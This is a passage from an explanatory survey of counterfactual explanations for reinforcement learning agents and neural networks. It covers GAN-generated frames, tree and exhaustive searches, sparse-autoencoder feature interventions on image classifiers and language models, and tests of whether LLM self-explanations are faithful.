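which is largest when the discriminator gives every action the same probability. The idea came from a method for recolouring pictures of flowers. If the code for a flower holds its shape and background but not its colour, the generator has to take the colour from elsewhere, and the user can pick any colour. Here the action takes the place of the colour. A weight, λ, sets how strongly training removes information about the action. If it is too low, the changes are nearly invisible, and if it is too high, the frames become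 distorted.

It might seem simplest to give G a probability of 1 for the foil. But the agent may never produce such an output, and G would then draw something unrealistic. Olson and colleagues instead look for a pattern of internal activity that the agent might plausibly have. They train another autoencoder, of a kind called a Wasserstein autoencoder, to compress z into 128 numbers, arranged so that small moves among these codes still decode into realistic values of z. Starting from the code for the real state, the search minimises

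‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

- z_w is the code that the search varies.
- E_w and D_w are the encoder and decoder of the Wasserstein autoencoder.
- a′ is the foil, and π(D_w(z_w), a′) is its probability under the new code.

The first term keeps the code near the original, and the second falls as the foil becomes more likely. Raising the foil's probability from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the search accepts that change if it adds less than 2.2 to the squared distance. The new code gives new action probabilities, and G combines them with the original 16 numbers to draw the counterfactual state.

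Small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, cover so few pixels that tiny errors in the background can outweigh their disappearance. During training, the method therefore ignores any pixel that is already within about two brightness levels, out of 255, of the right value, though bullets still vanish occasionally.

In Q*bert, where the agent hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its squares, one counterfactual state showed that the agent would have gone up and left if the square up and to the right had already changed colour. Another, from the submarine game Seaquest, contained two submarines, which never happens in the game.

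The search was possible even though the network was unreadable, because it did not require knowing what any of the 256 numbers in z meant. However, the method needs access to the agent's internal layer, so someone who can only watch the agent play cannot use it.

### Finding the agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues first tested whether the method's frames looked real. Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Frames from the game averaged 4.97, frames from the method 4.00, and frames from a version of the method without the encoder, the discriminator and the Wasserstein autoencoder 1.93. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but it was nearly a full point, and the researchers called their frames close to the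 game but not perfect.

In the 2019 study, participants also rated how well they understood the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. Fifteen gave a higher rating afterwards, eight a lower one and seven the same. These were only self-ratings, so for the 2021 study the researchers designed a task with a right answer.

A second Space Invaders agent was trained with its own ship hidden from it, because other flaws had proved too easy to notice. An agent that couldn't see half of the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time under the barriers. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost as well as the normal one, and its play looked similar.

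Sixty new participants watched a video of each agent, said which one they thought was faulty, and guessed whether it could not see the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied 20 frames with explanations, ten from each agent, and noted what each agent seemed to pay attention to. Half of the participants were shown generated counterfactual states as explanations, while the rest were shown the nearest real frame in which the agent had taken a different action, chosen from 25 million recorded frames by comparing values of z. The changes were highlighted in both cases. Finally, participants saw a chart of their own notes and answered the original questions again.

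| Explanation | Found the faulty agent from the video | Found it after the explanations | Also named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual state | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had identified the flaw from the videos. Guessing would get both answers right about 12.5 per cent of the time, so the real frames hardly helped. Even among 25 million frames, the nearest one often differed from the original in many ways, with aliens appearing or vanishing. In one example for the faulty agent, the ship had moved too, which hid the flaw, whereas the ship never moved in the pictures generated for that agent.

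This is good evidence that the pictures can help people find a fault, though the comparison was not exact. For the generated pictures, the researchers chose the foil that required the largest change, and for the real frames, the one that required the smallest. They also doubled λ for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see. The task also required people only to notice which object stayed still, not to work out how an object would have to change.

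### Translating frames from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL, which Huber and colleagues developed with Olson as a co-author, uses recordings of the agent's play rather than the agent's internal layers. It sorts the recorded frames by the action the agent took. A generator then learns to translate a frame from the "left" group into one that belongs in the "right" group while keeping everything else the same, much like turning horses into zebras in photographs.

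The generator G takes a frame s and a foil a′, and returns a new frame, G(s, a′). A discriminator learns both to tell real frames from generated ones and to guess which action the agent takes in a frame. Training penalises the generator in three ways:

- when the discriminator recognises the new frame as generated;
- when the discriminator gives the foil a low probability, with a penalty of −log D(a′ | G(s, a′));
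- when translating the frame to the foil and back to the original action, a, does not restore it, with a penalty of ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between pixels.

The third penalty discourages needless changes. If the generator removes an alien that has nothing to do with the action, it has to put the same alien back in the same place.

When recording the agent, Huber and colleagues made it act at random a fifth of the time so that it would reach more varied states, but discarded the frames with random actions. They also removed duplicates and balanced the number of frames for each action. Without these steps, validity for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

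They compared the two methods on three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and on the two Space Invaders agents from the 2021 study. The table shows the share of counterfactual states that were valid.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard reward | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
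| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53% | 17% |

The agents had five or six actions to choose from, so a frame picked at random from a collection with equal numbers for each action would be "valid" 17 to 20 per cent of the time. In four of the five cases the older method did about as well as chance, because its search ensures that the altered internal activity leads to the foil, but not that the picture generated from that activity does. People had still used such pictures to find the faulty agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that they succeeded because the encoder and generator do not change whatever the agent ignores, which is enough to reveal an object that the agent cannot see.

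GANterfactual-RL also fails often, for a reason that applies to surrogates too. Its generator is trained against the discriminator's guess at the agent's response, so it can produce images that match the guess but don't get that response from the agent. The validity test also has a weakness. The agents normally receive four successive frames, from which they can detect movement, but both methods generate only one. Huber and colleagues repeated that frame four times, so the agent received a scene in which nothing moved, which may have caused some of the failures.

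In the GANterfactual-RL user study, people saw five important moments from each Pac-Man agent's play and had to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored one point for each of the three agents they got right. The average score was 0.80 without counterfactual states, 1.18 with those from the older method and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL, which was significantly better than both alternatives. In an earlier study with a similar task, saliency maps gave no benefit over showing the moments alone.

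Understanding an agent's strategy did not help participants choose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues think this choice also requires knowledge of the game. In Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Participants were also no more satisfied with the counterfactual states than with no explanation, and several complained about visual flaws.

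### Searching the agent's possible futures

Neither of these methods considers whether play could ever lead from the original state to the counterfactual one. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, make this a requirement. Their method looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the agent takes the foil. It scores each sequence by

L = α·R + β·F + γ·S,

where lower is better and α, β and γ are weights.

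- R is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself. Gajcin and Dusparic call it fidelity, though it has nothing to do with the fidelity of a surrogate.
- S is 1 minus the share of simulated runs in which the agent takes the foil at the end of the sequence.

One of the games used to test RACCER is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls can block the shot, and they can reappear after the agent removes them. Suppose a user asks why the agent didn't shoot, the weights are equal, and the longest sequence allowed is 20 actions. Walking around a tree takes two moves, which the agent would make with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and it then shoots in nine out of ten simulated runs. The score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. Chopping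 down the tree takes one action and always leads to a shot, but the agent would do it only one time in ten, so the score is 0.05 + 0.9 + 0 = 0.95. RACCER would pick the walk around the tree because it has the lower score.

The method builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. At each step it selects a promising or little-explored branch, tries every action from there in a simulator, and scores the resulting states. After 300 steps it returns the best-scoring state in which the agent takes the foil.

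RACCER found counterfactuals for 75 per cent of 500 states in the dragon game, and all of these counterfactuals were valid and obeyed the game's rules. GANterfactual-RL returned one for every state, but only 58 per cent were valid and 76 per cent obeyed the rules. In most of the cases where RACCER found nothing, a well-trained agent would never have taken the foil action. The comparison favoured RACCER, because it filters out invalid answers and can't break the rules of its simulator, and because GANterfactual-RL was designed for images. Even so, returning no explanation seems better than returning an invalid one.

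Gajcin and Dusparic describe RACCER as suitable for any agent because it doesn't use the network's weights. But it needs a simulator, and it calculates F from the agent's estimated value for each action. Someone who can see only the agent's choices would not have those values.

In a user study, 121 people learned about two agents from explained examples and then predicted the agents' actions in new states. They were right 76 per cent of the time with RACCER and 71 per cent with GANterfactual-RL, a small but statistically significant difference. When asked which agent to use for a quick or a cheap solution, they chose correctly 53 and 59 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

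RACCER also answers a slightly different question. The user asked why the agent did not shoot now, but RACCER finds what could happen next that would lead it to shoot. After several moves, the agent is in a different place and the trees may have changed, so the user has to work out which of these differences mattered.

### The nearest state, reachable or not

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, instead deliberately include states that the agent may never reach, to test what the agent's decision depends on. Their method requires each state to be a list of named features. The distance between two states is the sum of the changes in the numerical features, plus 1 for each non-numerical feature that differs.

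STACHE starts from the real state and checks every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on, continuing only from states in which the agent's action stays the same. Because it checks states in order of distance, the first ones it finds with a different action are the nearest. The answer is exact, and the method requires only the agent's action in each state it checks.

It also returns the whole connected set of states in which the action doesn't change. In the Taxi game, a trained agent at the passenger's location picked the passenger up, and the set contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. If the taxi was one square away, or the passenger was somewhere else, the agent drove instead. When the same agent was driving south to fetch a passenger, the set contained 125 states. A half-trained agent drove north in that situation, away from the passenger,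 and any single change altered its action. An engineer could use this to recognise a decision that is little more than an accident of training.

However, STACHE finds the smallest change that leads to *any* other action. If a user asks about a specific alternative action (a foil), the search may stop at states where the agent takes a third action. It would have to continue through those states to find the nearest one where the agent takes the action the user named.

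Exact search also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 38 whole-number features that can each go up or down, there are 76 states one step away, 73,188 exactly three steps away and about 21 million five steps away. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops after finding the nearest counterfactuals, but that doesn't help much when the nearest ones are many steps away. They acknowledge that the results would be hard to interpret if the features were raw pixels.

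### A bike-sharing system

Most of these methods have been applied only to games. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) released a software library called EARL and tried it on a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. A deep agent moves bikes among five stations to prevent shortages. Each state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at a station, the weather and whether it is a holiday. For each action, the agent picks a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and the number to move, up to ten.

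One study compared GANterfactual-RL, adapted to work with numbers instead of images, with three versions of RACCER. The original version uses a tree search to find what would have to happen next for the agent to decide differently. RACCER-Advance looks for the same thing with an evolutionary search over action sequences. RACCER-Rewind also uses an evolutionary search, but it goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now.

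The researchers selected the 100 states where the choice of action mattered most. They counted an explanation as plausible if it satisfied three rules, including that no station could hold more bikes than its capacity.

| Method | States explained | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 99% | 14 to 16 hours | under 0.001 seconds | 82% | 69% |
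| RACCER | 99% | none | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 99% | none | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 99% | none | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

One method needs a long preparation and then answers instantly, but nearly a fifth of its answers are impossible. The other gives possible answers, but each takes from half a minute to over three minutes. An operator who reviews a few strange decisions at the end of the day could wait that long, but someone supervising the system as it runs probably could not.

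The number of changed features, in the last column, concerns me more than the times. Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. It is hard to see what a person would learn from "the agent would have acted differently if these 26 numbers had been different". The method makes some of these changes unavoidable, because bikes move and the weather changes while the agent takes its next steps.

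The test was also easier than answering a real why-not question. Because there were so many possible actions, the researchers did not specify an alternative action as the foil and accepted any state in which the agent's action changed. Moving six bikes instead of seven would have counted, so the 99 per cent in the table doesn't show how often the methods could explain why the agent didn't send bikes to a particular station.

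According to Gajcin and colleagues, earlier work had applied counterfactual explanations to agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. They present EARL as a step towards realistic systems, but recommend it for smaller-scale scenarios and controlled environments. They say the main problem is implausible answers for methods that learn from recordings, and slowness for methods that search a simulator. They did not test whether the explanations helped people.

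### Continuous actions and questions in plain language

When an agent controls a robot's motor or a pump, its action is a setting on a continuous scale, and almost any change to the state will alter that setting slightly. Finding a state that leads to a different action is therefore not enough to produce a useful counterfactual. Someone has to decide how large the difference must be, and users rarely think in those terms. An engineer is more likely to ask why a controller was not more cautious than why it did not apply 5.2 volts.

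*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn such questions into calculations. The reinforcement learning agent it explains sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at the right levels. Two more tanks drain into these from above, so each pump affects several levels. One language model interprets the user's question and picks a suitable tool, and another describes the result in words. Three more write, check and repair any code needed. With GPT-4.1, the system picked the right tool for 96.7 per cent of questions.

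A user can ask what would have happened if the agent had held a particular voltage for some time. She can also ask about a style of behaviour, such as a more cautious or more aggressive one. The system then changes the agent's series of actions by the formula

new action now = previous new action + α × (agent's action now − previous new action).

An α below 1 gives a more cautious series and an α above 1 a more aggressive one. Suppose the agent raises a voltage from 2 to 6 and keeps it there. With α = 0.5, the voltage goes to 4, then 5, then 5.5. With α = 1.5, it jumps to 8, falls back to 5 and then rises to 6.5. The language model picks α from the user's wording, so the user can also ask for "calm" or "bold" behavior.

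Finally, the user can propose a different policy in words, such as switching a pump between two fixed voltages depending on the water level. The system writes a program for that policy and runs it in a simulator. Earlier comparisons of outcomes usually changed a single action rather than the whole policy.

None of these answers is a counterfactual state, so an engineer can't learn from them which water levels would have made the controller raise the voltage less sharply.

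## Stating the change in the network's internal features

Browne and Swift imagined a counterfactual explanation that changes the activity of a hidden unit instead of the image. In their example, a network labels an image "building", and the explanation is that hidden unit 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activity of 0.32. If its activity had been 0.87, the network would have answered "car". They admitted the example was contrived. But if hidden units had known meanings, an explanation of how a network labeled a photograph could use terms as familiar as "income" on a loan application.

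This statement works only if three conditions hold. The unit must respond to hubcaps and little else, or "hubcap" is the wrong word for it. Its activity must influence the answer, not just tend to be high when the picture shows a car. The unit must also be able to reach an activity of 0.87 while the rest of the network stays roughly the same.

In 2020, researchers could seldom assume that a unit had one clear meaning. Browne and Swift describe work by Olah and colleagues, who found a unit that responded to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, much like the human category "sports ball". They also found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. If higher activity in the cat, fox and car unit would have changed the network's answer, nobody could say whether the picture needed to look more like a fox or more like a car. Superposition would explain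 why such unrelated things share a unit.

A feature may instead correspond to a pattern across many units, called a direction, in which the units' activities stay in fixed proportion to one another. Browne and Swift pointed out that looking for directions makes a match with a human concept more likely, but that there are essentially infinitely many directions to search.

### Finding a direction

If researchers already have a concept in mind, they can collect examples with and without it and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. The probe's weights give a direction in that activity that represents the concept. Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting the average activity for the examples without the concept from the average for the examples with it.

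A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It rewrites the network's activity h as a sum of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength c:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

A sparse autoencoder has far more directions, or features, than the network has units, but training allows only a few to have nonzero strength for any one input. Without that limit, it could spread every image across all its features, and no single feature would need to mean anything. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 141.1 million small images of tissue to turn 1,536 numbers per image into 12,288 features. Researchers usually name each feature by looking at the examples in which it is strongest. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but to predict a layer's output from its input.

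None of these tools shows that the network uses a feature. To test whether it does, researchers set the feature to a chosen strength, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes.

### One intervention, worked through

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units with activities p and q, and the network outputs "car" if 2q − p is at least 0 and "building" otherwise. A hubcap feature of strength 1 adds 0.6 to p and 0.8 to q. A window feature of strength 1 adds 0.8 to p and subtracts 0.6 from q. Since p rises with both hubcaps and windows, it has no single meaning.

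1. Run the network on a photograph and record the activities. Here p is 0.5 and q is 0, so the score is −0.5 and the answer is "building".
2. Translate the activities into features. A hubcap strength of 0.3 and a window strength of 0.4 give exactly these values.
3. Raise the hubcap strength to 0.9 and leave the window strength alone. The increase of 0.6 adds 0.36 to p and 0.48 to q.
4. Put the new activities, 0.86 and 0.48, in place of the old ones and run the rest of the network. The score is now 0.96 − 0.86 = 0.10, so the answer is "car".

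The answer changes once the hubcap feature's strength reaches 0.8. The explanation is therefore that the network would have answered "car" if the hubcap feature had been at 0.8 instead of 0.3 and the window feature had stayed the same.

A smaller internal change, lowering p by 0.1 and raising q by 0.2, also brings the score to 0. Its straight-line distance is about 0.22 instead of 0.5. In terms of features, it makes the hubcap slightly stronger and the window weaker. A person can still interpret a change to two features, but in a network with thousands, the smallest change would usually alter a great many of them slightly. Changing only one or two named features generally requires a larger change, but one that a person can understand.

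### Changing an agent's plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a deep agent that had learned to play it without a model of the environment. Each of the agent's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from a square's numbers whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. They trained other probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than ones given only the board, so the agent seemed to have already worked out much of its route.

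To change the plan, the researchers added a probe's weights for a chosen answer, such as "never", to the numbers for a square. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on that route. They also added the weights for the direction that would start the agent or the box along the long route. They counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

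| What they added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route: trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route: random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route: trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route: random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random numbers were about as large as the trained ones. They sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, but the trained probes worked much more often.

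Suppose a user asks why the agent didn't take the long route. The answer "it would have if it had not planned to take the short one" rules out an agent that merely reacts to each position, even though it sounds almost circular. No counterfactual state could provide this answer, because the board stays the same and only the plan changes. An engineer would next want to know how the agent arrived at the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this process for a similar network. That network extends possible routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can emerge.

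Sokoban was a favourable case. The agent received the board as a symbolic grid, and its internal activity had the same layout, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan.

### Changing what a language model is about to write

A language model has no such grid, so researchers have to find its features first. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a type of transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated California features recorded from a question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento" instead. This gives the readable counterfactual explanation that the model would have said "Sacramento" if it had represented the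 state as California.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied why a model writes "an" rather than "a". After the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest of the Qwen-3 models they analysed in this way already had features for "accountant" active, and it wrote "an". Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely. The same interventions had little effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default.

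The best-known experiment of this kind examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

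Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce this result, because the model is proprietary. Several groups have therefore tried similar experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyming sound and strengthened those for another. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces a network's activity at one point with its activity from a run on another prompt, in this case one with a different rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin tried both kinds of intervention on much smaller models.

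| Experiment | Model | What changed | How often the new rhyme appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned-word features at the line break | 70%, over 25 poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Larger Qwen-3 models | Sound features at the end of the first line | About 40%, using couplets from a set of 985 |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | All activity in the best layer at the line break | 63%, over 5 pairs of prompts with 20 samples each |
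| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | All activity in any one layer at the line break | Almost never |
| Jacopin | Small open models | All activity in every layer at the line break | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 with no change |

The 40 per cent figure is better than it looks, because the largest of those models found a perfect rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without any intervention.

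Ma and Rui's experiment shows why a probe is not enough. In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But only Gemma-3-27B used that information to produce its rhyme. The other two relied on the last word of the first line instead, so a statement like "it would have rhymed differently if its activity at the line break had been different" would be false for them.

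Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models and had more success. They added a difference of averages to the activity at a single point, and most of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. But the consistent results came from changing the activity at the last word of the first line. If a model keeps referring back to that word, the intervention may do little more than changing the word itself would. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models seldom adjusted the words before the new rhyme to lead up to it, so they seemed to choose a sound in advance without planning the line around it.

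When Jacopin injected a word's features at the line break, the word became the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the original finding applies, not as refuting it. That seems right, because the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters and Jacopin used a different method to find features.

### Image classifiers

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) comes close to the hubcap example. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a ten-class classifier, then gave the classifier a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball. The classifier labeled it "church". After Flovik suppressed the "church" feature by adjusting the classifier's weights, the label became "golf ball". That was only one photograph, but on the whole test set the same weight adjustment reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly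 affected the other classes.

Explaining the answer "church" by a "church" feature is not very informative. A "tower" feature, which responded to both churches and petrol pumps, was more informative. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, perhaps because the classifier could also recognise those by their steeples and stained glass. The classifier also became slightly better at recognising chainsaws, which would be hard to predict from the feature's name.

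*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes edits to a scene classifier's internal representation of one photograph. Replacing the road with a building changed the answer to "outdoor apartment building", with 22 per cent confidence. Replacing a building with an aeroplane changed it to "runway", with 57 per cent confidence. Removing the road or the building without adding anything did not change the answer. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that the classifier gave its original answer because of the road, even though it is true that the answer would have been "apartment building" if the road had been a building.

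Qin and colleagues ran a larger test on models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides. These models divide a slide into tiles and weight some more than others. SCALE strengthens a chosen feature in the tiles with the most weight, uses a diffusion model to draw the changed tissue, and runs the original model on the new images. They tested nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides from 101 cases, and the probability of the foil generally rose as they edited more of each slide.

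The amount of editing needed varied greatly. For colon cancer, changing about 6 per cent of the tissue brought the probability of "tumour" close to 100 per cent. Making the model classify a head-and-neck tumour as positive for human papillomavirus took much more editing. The probability passed 50 per cent only after edits to half the tissue, and editing all of it raised the probability to only about 70 per cent. This suggests that the chosen feature captures only part of what the model uses for this classification.

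In a blinded review, six pathologists judged SCALE's tissue images more plausible than those from other methods in 91.7 per cent of comparisons. But a diffusion model can add details that don't affect the classifier's output, as it can with faces, so a plausible image doesn't establish which details changed the diagnosis.

### Missing features and misleading names

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The transcoder never reproduces the model's activity perfectly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. The method also takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The condition that everything else stayed the same therefore covers much of the model's activity that nobody can name.

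The names given to features can also be wrong. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) argues against naming an image feature after the parts of the picture where it is most active. The networks in the study mix information from across the image, so a feature may be active in one place because of something elsewhere. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed the eyes and nose, so it would have been wrong to tell a user that the answer depended on an open mouth.

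The method that found the view down a receding railway track uses a public collection of 6,144 features with automatically generated names. Bender and colleagues report that the feature named "bin" changed the body of the railway car. They recommend ignoring the names and judging each feature by comparing pictures generated before and after an intervention on it. This helps when the pictures differ in one obvious way, but some of the track edits changed the whole scene.

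### Strengths that never occur

In the worked example, suppose the hubcap feature never rises above 0.6 in any real photograph. The statement about a strength of 0.8 would still be correct, but it would describe a state that no real photograph produces.

Many experiments change features by this much. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to apply six times the features' normal strength, and the effect began at about four times. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied one set of rhyme features by −3 and the other by 7. Jacopin found that the best setting ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model, the transcoder and the rhyme. With one model, replacing a single injected feature changed the rise in the new word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

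Changing a feature's activation by a large amount can show that the feature can produce an output, but it is weaker evidence that a change of ordinary size would have altered the output in the case someone asked about. The network may also behave unreliably at activation strengths that never occurred in training, as it does on images unlike its training data.

Bender and colleagues avoid the most extreme cases by recording the lowest and highest strength of each feature across a set of real images and staying within that range. With the hubcap feature limited to 0.6, the score in the worked example rises only to −0.2 and the answer remains "building". To change the answer, one would also have to lower the window feature from 0.4 to 0.3. Their method allows such pairs of changes because a single feature often can't change the answer within its normal range. But two strengths that are each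 normal may never occur together, and the method doesn't check for that.

### Several accounts of one network

The same activity can be divided into features in more than one way. In the worked example, raising q from 0 to 0.25 without changing p also brings the score to 0. If someone had trained a different autoencoder and named that direction "chrome", the explanation would be that the network would have answered "car" if it had detected more chrome. That explanation is as true of the network as the one about hubcaps.

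The problem also arises in practice. On synthetic pictures of squares, Bender and colleagues found that one automatic method recovered the squares' positions but mixed the horizontal and vertical axes, because nothing in the data favoured one pair of axes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found similar ambiguity in whole explanations of networks. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, a single part could have several interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the network's internal activity equally well.

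This matters less for a counterfactual explanation than for a complete account of how a network works. The loan applicant also had two true answers, one about income and one about her years in the job. But those answers used the bank's categories, whereas "hubcap" and "chrome" are names researchers gave to directions. If both pass the same tests, nobody can claim that the network really detects hubcaps rather than chrome. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that researchers could settle for explanations that predict a network's behaviour or let people control it. A counterfactual explanation that has passed an intervention test meets that standard, but only for the kinds of change tested.

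### If the activity changed, or if the world did

The explanation "the network would have answered 'car' if its hubcap feature had been stronger" describes a change in the network's activity, not in the picture. Even if it is true, the network might not have answered "car" if the photograph had shown a hubcap. A real hubcap comes with a wheel and probably a road, which would change many other features too.

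Bender and colleagues measured this gap with a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They chose its training photographs so that it would learn to rely on jets of water. For each feature, they counted how many photographs should change class according to a linear approximation of the classifier. They then drew the changed pictures and ran the real classifier on them.

For the water-jet feature, the approximation predicted 444 changes of class. The real classifier assigned a new class to 109 of the redrawn pictures, and in 92 of those the intended feature had also moved in the right direction. For a feature automatically named "hertfordshire", the approximation predicted 309 changes, but only 4 met both conditions. Errors in the approximation and in the drawing probably explain some of the drop, but looking only at the internal changes would still have greatly overstated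 the second feature's importance.

Qin and colleagues state that they use "counterfactual" to mean a deliberate change to an input or representation, not in the sense of a formal causal model. Their redrawn pictures can show what tissue would have led the model to predict a papillomavirus infection, but not what this patient's tissue would have looked like if she had been infected.

Changing the Sokoban agent's internal plan doesn't correspond to any change in the board. Such a change is useful to an engineer who wants to know how the agent decides, but a loan applicant can't act on a statement about a hidden unit. She couldn't check it either, because these interventions require access to the network's internal activity, which a company can prevent by keeping its weights secret.

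## Asking language models for their own counterfactuals

A language model takes text as its input, so a person can usually read a changed input as easily as the original. Replacing "two years' experience" with "five years' experience", for example, doesn't require a generator to make the result look realistic. A language model can also write the changed input itself. A user can ask what would have led to a different answer and get a fluent reply, without a gradient, a solver or access to the weights.

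The network is still opaque, however, and a fluent reply is not evidence of how it reached its decision. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that producing an explanation is another run of the model, and argues that the explanation is therefore not grounded in the run it is supposed to explain. A model that explains itself in the same conversation does process the original question again, so the explanation could draw on some of the same internal activity, but someone has to test it. People are unreliable in a similar way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

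### Decide, edit, decide again

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tested such explanations by checking whether a model's later answers were consistent with them. For counterfactuals, the test has three steps, shown here with a film review from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026).

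1. The model classifies the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative.
2. The researchers ask it to change the review as little as possible so that the classification becomes positive. It writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising".
3. They give the edited review to the same model in a new conversation, and it answers "positive".

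A model's edit is valid if the model gives the target answer when it solves the edited problem in a new conversation. The conversation must be new because the earlier one contains the target, which the model can repeat without solving the problem. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to rewrite school maths problems so that the answer would become a particular number. One model, Mistral-Small-24B, never gave that number when it solved its rewritten problems in a new conversation, but gave it 86 per cent of the time when the earlier conversation was still in view.

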